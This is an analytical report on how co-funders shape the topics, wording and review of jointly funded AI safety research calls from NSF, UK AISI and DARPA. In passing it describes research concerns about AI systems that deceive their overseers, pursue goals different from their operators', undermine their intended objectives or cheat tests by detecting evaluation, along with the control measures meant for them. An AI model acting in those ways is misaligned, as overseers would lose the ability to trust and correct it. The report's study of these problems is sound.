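The last column relies partly on dates. NSF planned the astronomy awards for 2024, and NSF AIVO (2025), the hub that connects the institutes, reported that two institutes joined the network in 2024. It listed only two new institutes in 2025, because NSF's other three institute awards continued work begun in 2020. "Strengthening AI", the theme closest to AI safety, therefore seems to have produced one institute instead of at least two. Astronomy, where a partner paid half, got its full number. The partner's money may have protected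 astronomy, but the astronomy awards also came from an earlier year's budget. NSF named only Capital One and Intel as partners when it announced the 2025 awards, so the Defense Department and NIST probably did not contribute.

A track can direct more money than its sponsor provides. NSF expected to spend $100 million on five institutes, about $20 million each, so two astronomy institutes would receive 40% of the total. The Simons Foundation offered 20% of the total, and NSF promised to match it. This arrangement changed NSF's spending only if the agency would otherwise have put less into astronomy.

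NSF required every proposal under "Strengthening AI" to address three goals. Systems should understand the concepts they use ("grounding"), change their behavior in response to feedback from ordinary users ("instructibility"), and act in line with facts, social expectations and human intentions ("alignment"). NSF treated proposals as unresponsive if they relied mainly on larger models and more data, unless the applicants gave a convincing reason to expect a breakthrough. These conditions probably narrowed the pool of applicants more than Capital One's name did.

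The theme led to the AI Research Institute on Interaction for AI Assistants (ARIA). Brown University leads it with a $20 million NSF grant and plans to develop assistants for mental and behavioral health (Brown University, 2025). HigherGov links the award to the 2023 call but does not name the theme. However, Capital One had agreed to support an institute in "Strengthening AI" and then supported ARIA, which connects the institute to the theme. The research plan also fits, since ARIA will define precisely what it means for a system to be aligned and develop ways to measure alignment, according to the award abstract on GrantEngine.

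Capital One announced a $5 million gift specifically for ARIA, paid at $1 million a year for five years. Brown University reported the gift as $1 million over the whole five years. Capital One's figure is more likely to be right, because the company is paying and its yearly and total amounts agree. At $5 million, the gift equals 25% of ARIA's $20 million and 5% of the $100 million that NSF announced for the round.

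NSF let applicants choose any area of use, so Capital One did not necessarily get research on its own business. NSF gave six examples, one of which included non-clinical aspects of mental health. A bank has no obvious stake in that subject, so the Brown team probably chose it.

NSF also let applicants to this theme add a page explaining why their institute was relevant to one or more of the partners. This gave the Defense Department and NIST, which had not yet decided whether to pay, a reason to join. Applicants could instead file a one-sentence statement that they would decline an award containing a named partner's money, so a researcher who objected to military funding could still apply. NSF offered no such option in the astronomy theme, where every institute would receive half its money from Simons.

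### Who chose the themes

A co-funder can steer research through a track only by influencing the list of themes or by offering money for just one of them. Of the four instruments, tracks leave the clearest published record, because NSF prints the sponsor's name beside the theme. But this doesn't show whether the sponsor proposed the theme or picked it from NSF's existing list.

The 2020 call, the first with company partners, suggests that the themes came first. The National Science Foundation (NSF) wrote that the companies "have indicated an interest in the themes". Google planned to give $5 million for an institute on human-AI interaction, according to FedScoop's *NSF’s new AI Institutes will leverage industry resources to expand network*. However, six of the eight themes were new that year, so NSF could also have written some of them with the companies in mind.

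NSF was more direct in 2023. In its *AI institutes Webinar Transcript*, program director James Donlon explained that the agency had chosen themes that were "an immediate priority for funding partners" and that researchers were ready to work on. Partners' interests therefore helped determine which subjects appeared in the call, although "funding partners" covers federal agencies as well as private funders.

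Capital One has described its role as "helping create and advise on" the institutes program. It cannot have helped create the program as a whole, which was in its fourth call when the company joined. It might have helped create "Strengthening AI", but a press release is weak evidence of that, and a mistake in the 2023 call is slight evidence against it. In the general passage on companies, NSF wrote that their donations were for institutes in Theme 2, the materials theme, even though Capital One was paying for Theme 3. This could be a simple error or left over from a draft that NSF wrote before Capital One joined.

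The materials theme predates its sponsorship. Serdar Ogut, another NSF program director, said at the webinar that it built on the Materials Genome Initiative, a federal effort that began in 2011 to speed up the discovery of new materials. Intel could have affected the timing or the wording, but the government already wanted this research.

NSF's main argument for tracks is that they let a partner add money for one subject without affecting funding for the others. Donlon told applicants to treat each theme as "an independent funding pool", so an astronomy proposal would not compete with one on alignment. Sethuraman Panchanathan, then NSF's director, said that partners in the second round had made six institutes possible in addition to the five that NSF was going to fund. If those six would not otherwise have existed, researchers in other subjects lost nothing. The argument is weaker for astronomy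 in 2023, because NSF had to put in as much as Simons did.

NSF also points to public consultation. It based the institutes program on a national AI research plan that drew on discussions among scientists and with the public. Donlon told FedScoop in 2020 that NSF looked for areas of national importance where researchers were ready to work at a larger scale. But the talks meant to refine that year's themes began with a webinar in September, after NSF had published the call in August. Consultation can produce far more good subjects than a program can fund, and a partner's offer can then decide which goes first. A list of the themes NSF considered and rejected would show how often this happened.

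Themes can also stay in place longer than planned. Granted AI, a company that sells grant-writing software, reported in September 2026 that no new competition had opened since the 2023 call.

### Topic examples in Fairness in AI

Applicants look for hints about what a sponsor wants even when the call contains none, and a company's name alone can influence what they think of proposing. Ogut said researchers often asked whether Intel's involvement meant materials proposals should relate to semiconductors. Ogut told them it did not, and NSF had deliberately left the theme open to any material or application. The Cornell institute's work on materials for energy, sustainability and quantum technologies supports that answer.

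A list of examples gives applicants much more guidance. In its 2019 call for Fairness in AI, NSF listed five broad topics, such as transparency and the detection of bias, and six kinds of technical contribution. It introduced both lists with "including but not limited to" or similar words. It also encouraged all areas of application and named speech, language, computer vision, logistics, educational technology and decision-making.

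Several of these match the business of Amazon, which sells a voice assistant and image-recognition software and runs a huge delivery network. Speech, language and vision are also standard branches of AI research, so NSF staff could easily have listed them on their own. Logistics is harder to explain that way, since it was not a leading subject in research on fairness. NSF did not name lending, hiring or policing, which were leading subjects, though "decision making" could include all three.

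NSF let each person take part in only one proposal, so even a weak hint could decide which idea a researcher submitted. Suppose a researcher has two equally good ideas and guesses that the one on the list has a 12% chance of funding and the other 10%. The researcher writes up the first. If everyone in this position does the same, even open-minded reviewers can't correct the imbalance, because they never see the unlisted ideas.

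The phrase "not limited to" still prevents staff from rejecting a proposal only because its topic is missing from the list, and it helps researchers who are confident enough to argue for an unusual idea. It probably helps newcomers less, because they have fewer other ways to learn what the agency likes. NSF was firmer about some subjects, telling applicants that work centered on differential privacy, a mathematical method for protecting individuals' data, would fit better in its cybersecurity program.

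The broad topics plausibly came from public sources rather than from Amazon. NSF cited a 2017 forum of the US National Academies and Britain's Royal Society that had identified trust, transparency, interpretability and fairness as major challenges, and a 2018 workshop that set out a theoretical research agenda on algorithmic bias. The areas of application are harder to trace to these meetings.

A co-funder with very little power could use topic examples to steer applicants. It would only need to see a draft and suggest a few words, which an agency might accept as harmless because the list is not binding. The published call would not show who suggested them, though comparing it with the workshop reports could identify additions.

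### Required sections and added criteria

Required sections steer applicants more strongly than examples, which applicants can ignore. For Fairness in AI, NSF required three sections: "Transformative research", "Embedding innovations in real systems" and "Evaluation". It returned proposals without review if any was missing. In the second section, applicants had to describe how their work would include testing, pilots or deployment in real systems. NSF also made this one of the program's added review criteria, asking reviewers "how effectively" each proposal did it.

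This favors teams that already have access to a working system. A group that works with a hospital or school district can describe a pilot in detail, including its data and who will run the test. A mathematician trying to prove whether two definitions of fairness can both hold may have no such partner. NSF named this kind of proof among its examples of suitable work, but the proposal could still lose points for lacking a convincing test.

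Other rules favored similar teams. NSF expected the lead researcher to have expertise in computer science, which made it hard for a lawyer or sociologist to lead a project. The minimum budget was $750,000, far more than a small theoretical study needs. NSF also wrote that funded projects "will enable broadened acceptance of AI systems". Research that might conclude nobody should use a system fits poorly with that goal.

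Amazon had reasons to like these rules. A company that deploys AI can use a tested method sooner than a theorem, and it benefits if the public accepts AI more readily. But NSF often asks for practical use without a company's encouragement. In the institutes program, it scores every proposal on "use-inspired" research, which is done with a use for society in mind. NSF revised its list of goals for institutes in 2020, when companies first joined, but it described the change as a way to separate two other goals, so the goal of practical use probably predates their involvement. The rule in Fairness in AI also makes scientific sense, because a method that removes bias from a test dataset may fail on real people.

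To steer applicants this way, a co-funder would need a say in the instructions for applicants and preferably in the review criteria too. Program staff would probably examine this larger role more closely than a comment on a list of topics. The result is easy to see in the published call, and the best test of its origin is to compare the call with similar programs that the same NSF division ran without a partner. A requirement that appears only in the joint program gives more reason to suspect the co-funder's influence than one that appears in all of them.

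### The Alignment Project's research agenda

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) put most of its guidance on topics in a separate document, *Our priority research areas*. It sets two goals: to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, and to design systems that do not attempt them. Under these goals, it lists questions for researchers in different disciplines. CIFAR (2025) listed eleven areas in its own call, including cryptography, game theory, cognitive science and interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model).

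It is easier to tell who wrote *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* (Hilton, 2025) than who wrote an NSF call. The agenda is a series of posts on a forum for alignment researchers. Its introduction appeared under AISI's name with eight authors, including Benjamin Hilton, Jacob Pfau and Geoffrey Irving. AISI has not said which parts its outside advisors influenced.

AISI welcomed projects on its two goals even if they addressed none of the listed problems. The rules for applicants nevertheless gave the list considerable weight. Besides making applicants choose a priority area, the UK AI Security Institute referred to the priorities at several other points in its application guidance:

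- In the problem statement, they could explain why the problem was relevant to the priorities.
- Under the "relevance" criterion, AISI "particularly" welcomed proposals that matched the priorities.
- Under the "actionable" criterion, projects needed clear outputs in line with the priorities, and reviewers were also to consider the needs of industry and regulators.

Applicants could also propose unlisted problems, because a proposal could pass the relevance test by advancing the priorities, filling a gap in knowledge or offering useful insights for policymakers. But applicants who chose a listed problem could point to AISI's explanation of why it mattered, while others had to make that case themselves in a 500-word statement that also had to cover the method and its novelty. Every proposal had to pass the relevance test, so a poor explanation could end the application at the first stage.

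The agenda also covers some areas in much more detail than others. AISI warned applicants that this mostly reflected what its staff and collaborators had worked on, not how important each area was. In its launch post, The Alignment Project gave the example of the many questions on scalable oversight and debate. Scalable oversight means supervising AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily check, and debate is a version in which AI systems argue against each other before a judge. Scalable oversight is also the first of two areas for new tests in UK AISI's *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, another part of the agenda. Whatever AISI intended, applicants in a detailed area get ready-made problems and a reading list, which make a good proposal easier to write.

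UK AISI had a serious reason for steering researchers. In an earlier agenda for its own alignment team, it argued that researchers find it hard to tell which problems are most critical, so they choose ones that are elegant or easy to test and neglect others that matter more. For the Alignment Project, AISI chose areas that it thought the AI safety community underrated. Funding the most popular topics would not have corrected this neglect. Steering also makes applicants depend heavily on AISI's judgment, and its staff may overrate the areas they know best.

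A co-funder could influence a priority document by helping to write it, by advising its authors or by having its own list of problems included. Anthropic, a member of the coalition from the start, had its list included. AISI suggested that applicants look for ideas in lists by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Redwood Research, a non-profit whose chief executive advises the project. CIFAR also linked to the Anthropic and Redwood lists. Anthropic could therefore show applicants its preferred problems without changing AISI's text. Its funding was probably not the reason its list was included, since AISI also included Google DeepMind's, and Google DeepMind is not among the project's listed funders.

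Links and named authors make this kind of influence easier to trace than a suggestion in an NSF draft, though private comments to the authors would leave no public record. AISI has said it wants future versions to cover the less detailed areas as thoroughly as the others. OpenAI and Microsoft joined after the first version appeared, so comparing the two versions could show whether the additions match the new members' interests or fill gaps AISI had already acknowledged.

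## How jointly funded calls define AI safety

Each call defines its subject, and its topic lists and required sections apply within that definition. Agency staff can reject a proposal that falls outside the definition, however good it is, so a co-funder that helps write the definition affects every applicant. The four main programs define their subjects quite differently. The table also includes AI Forge, a US government program from June 2026 that lists no private sponsors.

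| Program | Aim | Failures or harms it covers | What falls outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | Systems whose safety developers can support with rigorous evidence | Crashes, wrong predictions, unjustified confidence, pursuit of unintended objectives | Attacks by adversaries, safety gained only through better ordinary performance |
| Alignment Project | AI that acts according to human goals | Unpredictable behavior, systems that undermine their intended objectives | AISI decides borderline cases |
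| Fairness in AI | Trustworthy systems that people accept | Bias, opacity, lack of accountability | Projects not driven by fairness or without new computing research |
| ReDDDoT | Technology that promotes public wellbeing | Harm to society, exclusion of affected communities | Most projects outside AI, biotechnology and disaster prevention |
| AI Forge | Reliable, understandable and secure AI for national security | Goals that diverge from operators' intent, deception, attacks | Work outside the published list of challenges |

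### What each program counts as a failure

The National Science Foundation (NSF) wrote in its call for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems that developers must ensure "undesirable system behaviors do not arise" after deployment. Some of these behaviors are obvious, like a crash. Others are "silent failures", such as a model reporting high confidence about data unlike anything in its training. NSF also included systems "competently achieving unintended objectives". For instance, a warehouse robot might learn to drive skillfully to the shelf where packages usually stood during training, even when the packages are somewhere else.

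NSF wanted "end-to-end" guarantees, which cover the whole system and not only its learned parts. A team building a delivery drone would have to state how the drone will behave and under what conditions, for example that it stays two meters from any person in winds below a set speed. Showing that the vision software recognizes 99% of pedestrians would not be enough. NSF conceded that verifying safety for every possible input may be impossible, so it also accepted evidence from test data that represented realistic but "appropriately pessimistic" conditions.

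NSF's exclusion of security research divided closely related problems. A team could study a car that misreads a stop sign covered in snow, but not one that misreads a sign an attacker has altered. NSF also ruled out projects that applied existing machine-learning methods without addressing safety characteristics such as uncertainty or rare events. Its examples of failure did not include harm from a system that works as its designers intended.

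The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) defines alignment as building systems that "operate according to our goals, without unintended or harmful behaviours". It focuses mainly on future models more powerful than today's, and cites small experiments suggesting that advanced AI could "actively undermine its intended objectives". NSF's call mostly describes systems that may fail in unfamiliar conditions, while AISI also wants protection against systems that work against their designers.

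That difference makes NSF's line between safety and security hard to apply to alignment. If a system might deceive the people who check it, a researcher has to treat the system itself as a possible adversary. This helps explain why AISI wants help from cryptographers. Two of the Alignment Project's advisors, the computer scientists Shafi Goldwasser and Andrea Lincoln, praise the project's search for "provable guarantees", and Goldwasser cites the risk of adversarial attacks as a reason.

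The introduction to Fairness in AI lists safety as one of the benefits AI can bring, along with economic growth and better health. The National Science Foundation wanted AI systems to be trustworthy, which it tied to fairness, transparency, explainability and accountability. By the 2021 call, it had added social biases and participatory design, in which the people a system affects help to design it. It also noted that different statistical measures of fairness can lead to different conclusions, and that choosing among them requires the views of policymakers, managers and the justice system.

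The definition of fairness thus became more social while Amazon was still paying about half the cost. In 2021, NSF also named face recognition as an area that needed fairness research, although critics had said Amazon's own face recognition software was biased. If Amazon had a say in the text, it didn't use that to keep the subject out. But the call kept the aim of "broadened acceptance".

ReDDDoT has the loosest definition. NSF and its five foundation partners wanted "ethical, legal, and societal considerations" to inform a technology from design to use, and NSF listed safety as one of eleven values. One suggested activity was to work out with others what principles such as safety and trust should mean in a given technology. Safe Learning-Enabled Systems required applicants to define safety for their own system precisely enough that it could be tested or proved.

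If a hospital wanted to use a model to decide which emergency patients doctors see first, a Safe Learning-Enabled Systems project could try to guarantee that the model passes unfamiliar cases to a nurse. A Fairness in AI project could test whether it underrates pain in some groups of patients, and a ReDDDoT project could involve patients and nurses in the decision to build it. A project to defend the model against data tampering would suit AI Forge if the team could show a use in national security. The Alignment Project would be interested mainly if the work taught researchers something about controlling much more capable systems.

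### AI Forge and the companies that helped define it

DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, developed AI Forge with NSF. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal office that works with companies on testing AI, is their close partner. DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026) lists 15 research challenges, five in each of three areas:

- Interpretability means making the behavior, decisions and effects of AI systems understandable to people.
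- Control means techniques for building systems that "reliably execute human intent".
- Adversarial robustness means keeping a system working as intended while an intelligent opponent attacks it.

The third area is the subject that NSF excluded in 2023. The exclusion kept that year's program from funding the same work as NSF's existing cybersecurity program. It probably didn't mean that NSF considered attacks irrelevant to safety, since NSF is a partner in both jointly funded programs.

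Several of the challenges are close to the Alignment Project's concerns. DARPA wants secure enclosures for AI agents because it assumes an agent "may not be inherently trustworthy", as its learned goals may differ from its operator's. It also wants tests that agents can't cheat by noticing that they are being tested. None of the 15 challenges is about bias or public participation. DARPA has also already taken the position that the benefits of systems that keep learning during use outweigh the risks, so researchers should find ways to secure them. A study that concluded the military shouldn't use such systems would be a poor fit for the call.

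It is less clear whether companies pay. *About AI Forge*, published by GovSignals, which runs the program's website, lists 13 government sponsors and no companies. Eleven of the sponsors are military or intelligence bodies. But DARPA describes a forum of industry, university and government members that will "identify, fund, and manage" research, and NSF uses similar words. Companies may also contribute in kind. Research teams can request cloud computing and credits for using advanced models, in addition to a project budget that was limited to $1.5 million in the first cycle. Neither agency names the supplier. There is no public evidence that any company has contributed cash.

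Companies helped define the research. DARPA based the challenges partly on a January 2026 workshop where eight developers of the most advanced AI models reached "consensus" with government officials, including the chief AI officers of more than 15 defense and intelligence agencies. DARPA tells companies that by taking part they can "help shape the verification infrastructure for the next generation of AI systems". In *AI Forge Program* (2026), it also warned universities that company representatives who join the forum may read the universities' descriptions of their research strengths. Grantees are expected to share their results under permissive licenses, which would let companies use them.

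The companies could influence only the challenges within the three research areas, which the White House had already named in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, six months before the workshop. A Governing Council picks the winning teams, and the non-profit Riverside Research handles submissions and contracts. It is unclear whether companies have seats on the council.

AI Forge is therefore only partly a public-sector comparison. No company is listed as a sponsor, but companies' role in setting its agenda is better documented than any role Open Philanthropy had in setting the agenda for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. As Aghion and Tirole's model of real authority would predict, a company's technical knowledge can give it a part in setting the agenda even if it contributes no money.

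The forum's members may also get a chance to change the definition every six months, when DARPA plans to revise the challenges. GovSignals has published the second list, which has nine challenges. It adds a fourth area, AI assurance, which covers how to justify continued trust in a system as conditions change. It also includes a separate challenge on controlling AI that does research and development on its own. NSF, by contrast, kept one definition for both deadlines of Safe Learning-Enabled Systems.

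### Where the wording of the 2023 call came from

Some of the wording in the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems call closely resembles *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021), a research agenda from 17 months earlier. The paper sets out four problems for machine-learning researchers: robustness, monitoring, alignment and "systemic safety", which means using machine learning to reduce wider risks such as cyberattacks. Other parts resemble the language of formal methods, the use of mathematics to prove that software or hardware meets a specification. NSF already had a program called Formal Methods in the Field and another on cyber-physical systems.

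| Wording in the 2023 call | Closest earlier source | Strength of the match |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems "rapidly increase in size, acquire new capabilities" and come into use where the stakes are high | First sentence of Hendrycks and colleagues' abstract | Nearly identical |
| Models "evaluated pointwise", with limited "coverage" | Hendrycks and colleagues | Same argument and two of the same terms |
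| "Unknown unknowns", "extreme events", "tail-risks" | Hendrycks and colleagues | Same terms, but common in engineering |
| "Competently achieving unintended objectives" | "Competent errors" in Hendrycks and colleagues | Same idea in different words |
| "Reverse-engineering" the "internal logic" of models | Open Philanthropy's 2021 request for proposals on alignment, which included interpretability | Same idea, widespread by 2023 |
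| "Specification", "verification", "synthesis", "mathematical proof" | NSF's work on formal methods | Standard terms of the field |
| "Learning-enabled" systems | DARPA's Assured Autonomy program, from 2017 | Same term, common among researchers by 2023 |

The first match is the strongest, because the call makes the same three claims as the paper, in the same order and almost the same words. It then says safety requires robustness to extreme events and monitoring for anomalies, the first two of the four problems. Whoever drafted that opening had probably read the paper or a text based on it, since two people are unlikely to write it independently.

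Several people could still have written the passage. Open Philanthropy's staff could have supplied it, since they followed this literature closely. An NSF program director could have found the paper, which was free to read, or an academic adviser could have passed it on. Hendrycks's funding doesn't identify the source, because as a doctoral student he held fellowships from both Open Philanthropy and NSF.

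How strongly the match suggests that Open Philanthropy supplied text for the call depends on how likely NSF staff were to borrow the sentence from the paper on their own. For example, suppose a reader initially thought it equally likely that Open Philanthropy had supplied text and that NSF had written the call alone. If a near copy of the sentence were four times as likely when Open Philanthropy supplied text, the match would raise the probability that it did from 50% to 80%. If a near copy were just as likely when NSF wrote the call alone, the match would not be evidence either way.

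The call excludes attacks, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues treat them as part of robustness, alongside rare accidents, and suggest that work on one may help with the other. The call also puts much more weight on precise specifications and proof than the paper does. Two of the four NSF program directors listed as contacts came from the division that funds formal methods, and a third came from the division that runs the cyber-physical systems program. The call was most likely written jointly, with the problem drawn from ideas in the AI safety community and much of the method from NSF's existing fields.

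The program description never mentions alignment, catastrophe or human extinction, although Open Philanthropy filed its grant under "potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence". Open Philanthropy described the aim as finding ways to "guarantee the safety" of machine-learning systems, while the National Science Foundation (NSF) referred to "user safety" when it announced the first awards. Each partner could find its own purpose in the call. Such wording makes cooperation easier, but it gave NSF's reviewers no instruction to prefer the projects most relevant to Open Philanthropy's main concern.

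A foundation can also influence definitions earlier, by paying for reports that agencies later consult. NSF justified its topics in Fairness in AI by citing a forum of the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $309,441 to the National Academies for research on machine learning in "safety-critical environments". There is no sign that NSF used that work for the 2023 call, but a later call could cite it as independent advice without mentioning who funded it.

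### The dispute over what counts as safety

Researchers disagree about whether a system that works as designed can still be unsafe. If a hospital's model sorts patients accurately and managers then dismiss half the nurses, an engineer may see no failure. Researchers who take a sociotechnical approach, which studies a technology together with the people and institutions around it, would count the result as a safety problem.

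The philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson, a former acting head of the White House science office, made the best-known case for this approach in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023). They called the "prevailing technical agenda" inadequate while governments were setting their research priorities. A model's effects depend on who uses it, on whom and for what purpose, so they argued that tests of the model alone can't establish that it is safe. They also objected to letting any one group of experts, least of all technologists, decide which risks matter. That objection applies directly to a call whose terms an agency and a single foundation settle in private.

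*Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) describes how the field's ideas develop in overlapping communities interested in existential risk and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. According to the paper, online forums, career advice, forecasting, research and prize competitions strengthen one another, and members carry the ideas into companies, universities and policy organizations. If this is right, phrases from *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* could reach an NSF call without any funder asking for them, though that wouldn't show that the ideas are wrong.

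Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) made a different criticism in *AI safety for everyone*. They reviewed several hundred papers and found a large body of safety research on practical problems in current systems, including adversarial robustness and interpretability. They argued that tying AI safety to existential risk excludes researchers who do this work and gives people who doubt that risk a reason to resist safety measures. Safe Learning-Enabled Systems fits their description of the field well, even though a foundation concerned with catastrophe helped fund it.

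The case for a narrower definition starts with the argument by Hendrycks and colleagues that companies have reasons to fix common faults but few to prepare for rare disasters, and that strict regulation usually comes only after a catastrophe. They also cite an estimate that about 75% of the decisions most critical to a system's safety come early in its development. On this view, public money should go early to areas where companies and regulators do too little. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) put safety at only 1% to 3% of AI publications and urged companies and public funders to spend at least a third of their AI research budgets on it.

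If that diagnosis is right, a wide definition can defeat the purpose of a safety program, because applicants can relabel work that already had funding. The investor Mike Solana made a cruder version of this argument in Semafor's *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'*, accusing advocates of diversity of a "purposeful confusion of terms". His charge of bad faith is unconvincing because policymakers had used "safety" broadly for some time. Wang (2024), in *Contesting AI Safety*, notes that the White House's 2022 blueprint for an AI bill of rights included discrimination and bias in its discussion of safe systems. But reviewers who can judge a proof about rare failures may be poor judges of a study of hospital staffing, which is a good reason to put the two in separate competitions.

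Some critics of the technical agenda don't want to broaden the term "safety". Kamala Harris, then the US vice president, said in November 2023 that governments must address "the full spectrum of AI risk", from threats to humanity to threats to individuals. Chen (2023), in *The Siren Song of “AI Safety”*, objected that even this speech tied policy to the idea of "safe AI". Others have looked for common ground. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) reports on a meeting, with Lazar among the organizers, that brought safety researchers together with specialists in fairness and accountability. The *Research Agenda for Sociotechnical Approaches to AI Safety* finds "significant overlap" in the outcomes that different groups want. Even when those groups agree on outcomes, a program still has to decide which proposals to fund.

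The calls partly support both sides. The demand for end-to-end guarantees favors harms that engineers can specify exactly, as the sociotechnical critics would expect. But private funders didn't always favor the technical definition. Five foundations backed ReDDDoT, although only part of its money was for AI. The claim that public funders neglect the risk of losing control of AI was stronger in 2021 than it is now, because the British government has since funded the Alignment Project and US agencies have created AI Forge. AI Forge's definition of safety leaves out fairness, even though the program has no private sponsors.

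Running separate programs with different definitions eases the conflict, because researchers excluded from one call can apply to another. NSF did this with its programs on fairness, safety and responsible technology. This works only while each kind of program is open, and the Fairness in AI program made its last awards in 2022.

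## Who reviews the proposals

Reviewers decide whether each proposal fits the call's definition of AI safety and whether it is any good. The National Science Foundation (NSF) and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) both describe how they organize this work. But there is no public list of the people who judged applications to Safe Learning-Enabled Systems or the Alignment Project, so most of the evidence about the reviewers is indirect.

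### Anonymous reviewers at the National Science Foundation

One program officer chooses the outside experts, usually three to ten, whom NSF consults on a proposal. According to NSF's slides for researchers (2019), officers find these reviewers through their own knowledge of the field, the proposal's references, conference programs, journal searches, former reviewers and applicants' suggestions. Researchers can also volunteer by writing to a program officer.

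Because the field is small, most of these sources lead to the same people. An officer who looked for reviewers in the reference lists of AI safety proposals would keep finding the same authors, some of whom have probably received money from Open Philanthropy. A panel could therefore lean toward people close to a co-funder without anyone intending it.

Nobody outside NSF can check whether this happened. In the form that panelists sign, NSF (2026) promises to keep their identity as reviewers of specific proposals confidential "to the maximum extent possible". Applicants receive copies of the reviews without names or affiliations. Anonymity lets a junior researcher criticize a senior one who may later judge the junior's proposal. But it also prevents an applicant who spots a weak argument in a review from knowing whether a co-funder's grantee wrote it. The observers from Open Philanthropy and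 Good Ventures were better placed to check, since they could watch the panel.

Panelists must also declare possible conflicts of interest to NSF. The program officer's own conflicts may matter more, because the officer both picks the reviewers and recommends the awards. Some officers are "rotators", researchers on temporary loan from an institution that receives NSF grants. *Opportunities to Strengthen Controls over Rotator Conflicts of Interest*, a 2015 report by the agency's inspector general, describes one case in which NSF knew of a rotator's conflicts on arrival but failed to manage them properly. NSF's files also contained inaccurate information about awards, and someone had bypassed a control meant to enforce a one-year cooling-off period after the rotator left. The case involved one person in one division, so it is weak evidence of how common such failures are. An AI safety program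 that borrowed its officer from the field would run the same risk.

### What Committees of Visitors can check

NSF opens its files to Committees of Visitors, groups of outside experts who inspect how a program or division has handled its proposals. According to NSF's *Committees of Visitors*, these committees assess the quality and integrity of a program's operations and the technical and managerial side of its decisions. NSF's standard template includes questions about whether the program used reviewers with suitable expertise and whether it recognized and resolved conflicts of interest.

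The public can see who these inspectors are. NSF's *Report of the 2020 Committee of Visitors* (2020), on the mathematics division, lists the committee's members and their employers, which include the Federal Reserve, Sandia National Laboratories and many universities. The reports are also public, but NSF told committees in its 2014 guidance to leave out confidential material and specifics about declined proposals. A committee could therefore report that a panel had too many people from one circle, but could not name them.

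A review of past decisions might also miss reviewers' ties to a co-funder. For a 2023 review in ocean sciences, NSF staff drew a random sample of decisions from several years, typically 5% of the total, and replaced any file that posed a conflict for a committee member. Suppose a safety program received 100 proposals and ten went to reviewers with close ties to the co-funder. A random sample of five files would contain none of those ten about 58% of the time. Committees often cover a whole division, as in NSF's *2022 BIO IOS COV Report* (2022), so a program with eleven awards in its first round could easily get little attention.

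The existing rules allow a better check, because the 2014 guidance lets program staff ask the committee specific questions. Staff could ask how many reviewers had held grants from a co-funder, and the committee could publish the number without naming anyone. No published report is known to give this number for Safe Learning-Enabled Systems.

Two changes in 2025 make the committees' work harder. In its December memorandum, NSF told staff that most panel summaries should be no longer than five sentences and need not comment on each review criterion. Committees and co-funders with access to the summaries will have less information about why a panel preferred one project to another. Earlier that year, NSF had closed twelve advisory committees, including the one for computer science (Cowing, 2025, *NSF Deletes Multiple Internal Advisory Committees*). The agency attributes the closures to an executive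 order on reducing the federal bureaucracy (NSF, *Advisory Committees*). Committees of Visitors had traditionally reported through these advisory committees, and it is unclear who outside the agency now discusses their findings on computing programs.

### The Alignment Project's advisors

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has been more open about its advisors than about its reviewers. It names seven people who "will guide the direction and research focus" of the Alignment Project. The table gives their posts as AISI or the British government lists them, along with any ties to funders, grantees, AI companies or the research agenda. A dash means the official lists show no such tie.

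| Advisor | Listed post | Relevant link |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Professor, Université de Montréal | Founded LawZero, which received a grant |
| Shafi Goldwasser | Research director, Simons Institute, UC Berkeley | – |
| Zico Kolter | Head of machine learning, Carnegie Mellon University | Sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation |
| Sydney Levine | Research scientist, Google DeepMind | Works at an AI company that is not a listed funder |
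| Andrea Lincoln | Assistant professor, Boston University | – |
| Marcelo Mattar | Assistant professor, New York University | – |
| Buck Shlegeris | Chief executive, Redwood Research | AISI recommended Redwood's list of problems to applicants |

AISI's website marks Levine's entry "TBC" and calls her a visiting research scientist, while the UK government lists her without either qualification.

Kolter has the closest tie to a co-funder. He joined OpenAI's board in August 2024 (OpenAI, 2024) and chairs its Safety and Security Committee. Fortune (2025) described the committee as a four-person panel that could halt the release of new AI systems it finds unsafe. It is now a committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company, and the foundation still named Kolter as chair in September 2026.

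The British government's press release announcing OpenAI's contribution lists Kolter, one of the project's advisors, only by his university post. The list doesn't mention that he sits on the board of OpenAI, one of the project's largest known funders, though Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* had called him an OpenAI board member when the project began.

It is hard to say which way this tie would push Kolter's advice. Someone who may have to stop a product launch on safety grounds has a strong reason to want good outside alignment research. He might also know OpenAI's problems best and so give them more weight than a professor without that seat would. Kolter was already an advisor in July 2025, about seven months before OpenAI's money became public, so OpenAI's contribution cannot simply have bought him the position.

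AISI gave the advisory board no stated role in scoring or selecting proposals, so a seat on the board does not show that someone helped choose the grantees. The phrase "direction and research focus" suggests that the advisors worked on the agenda. That work could still have affected the selection, because the agenda determined which proposals were easy to justify.

### Conflicts of interest and the LawZero grant

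The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has not published the names of the assessment panel or the Selection Board. In its answers to applicants, it described the panel as "independent of the Research Sponsors". These sponsors are the AISI researchers who had helped applicants revise their proposals, so the description does not rule out panel members employed by Anthropic or Microsoft.

The same document has one sentence on conflicts of interest, which says they "will be considered" from the review of first-stage applications onward. It does not define a conflict or explain what happens when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) finds one. AISI's application guidance does not address conflicts of interest, although it lets each funder score applications. A foundation could therefore score a proposal from a team it already supports, unless AISI has an unpublished rule against this.

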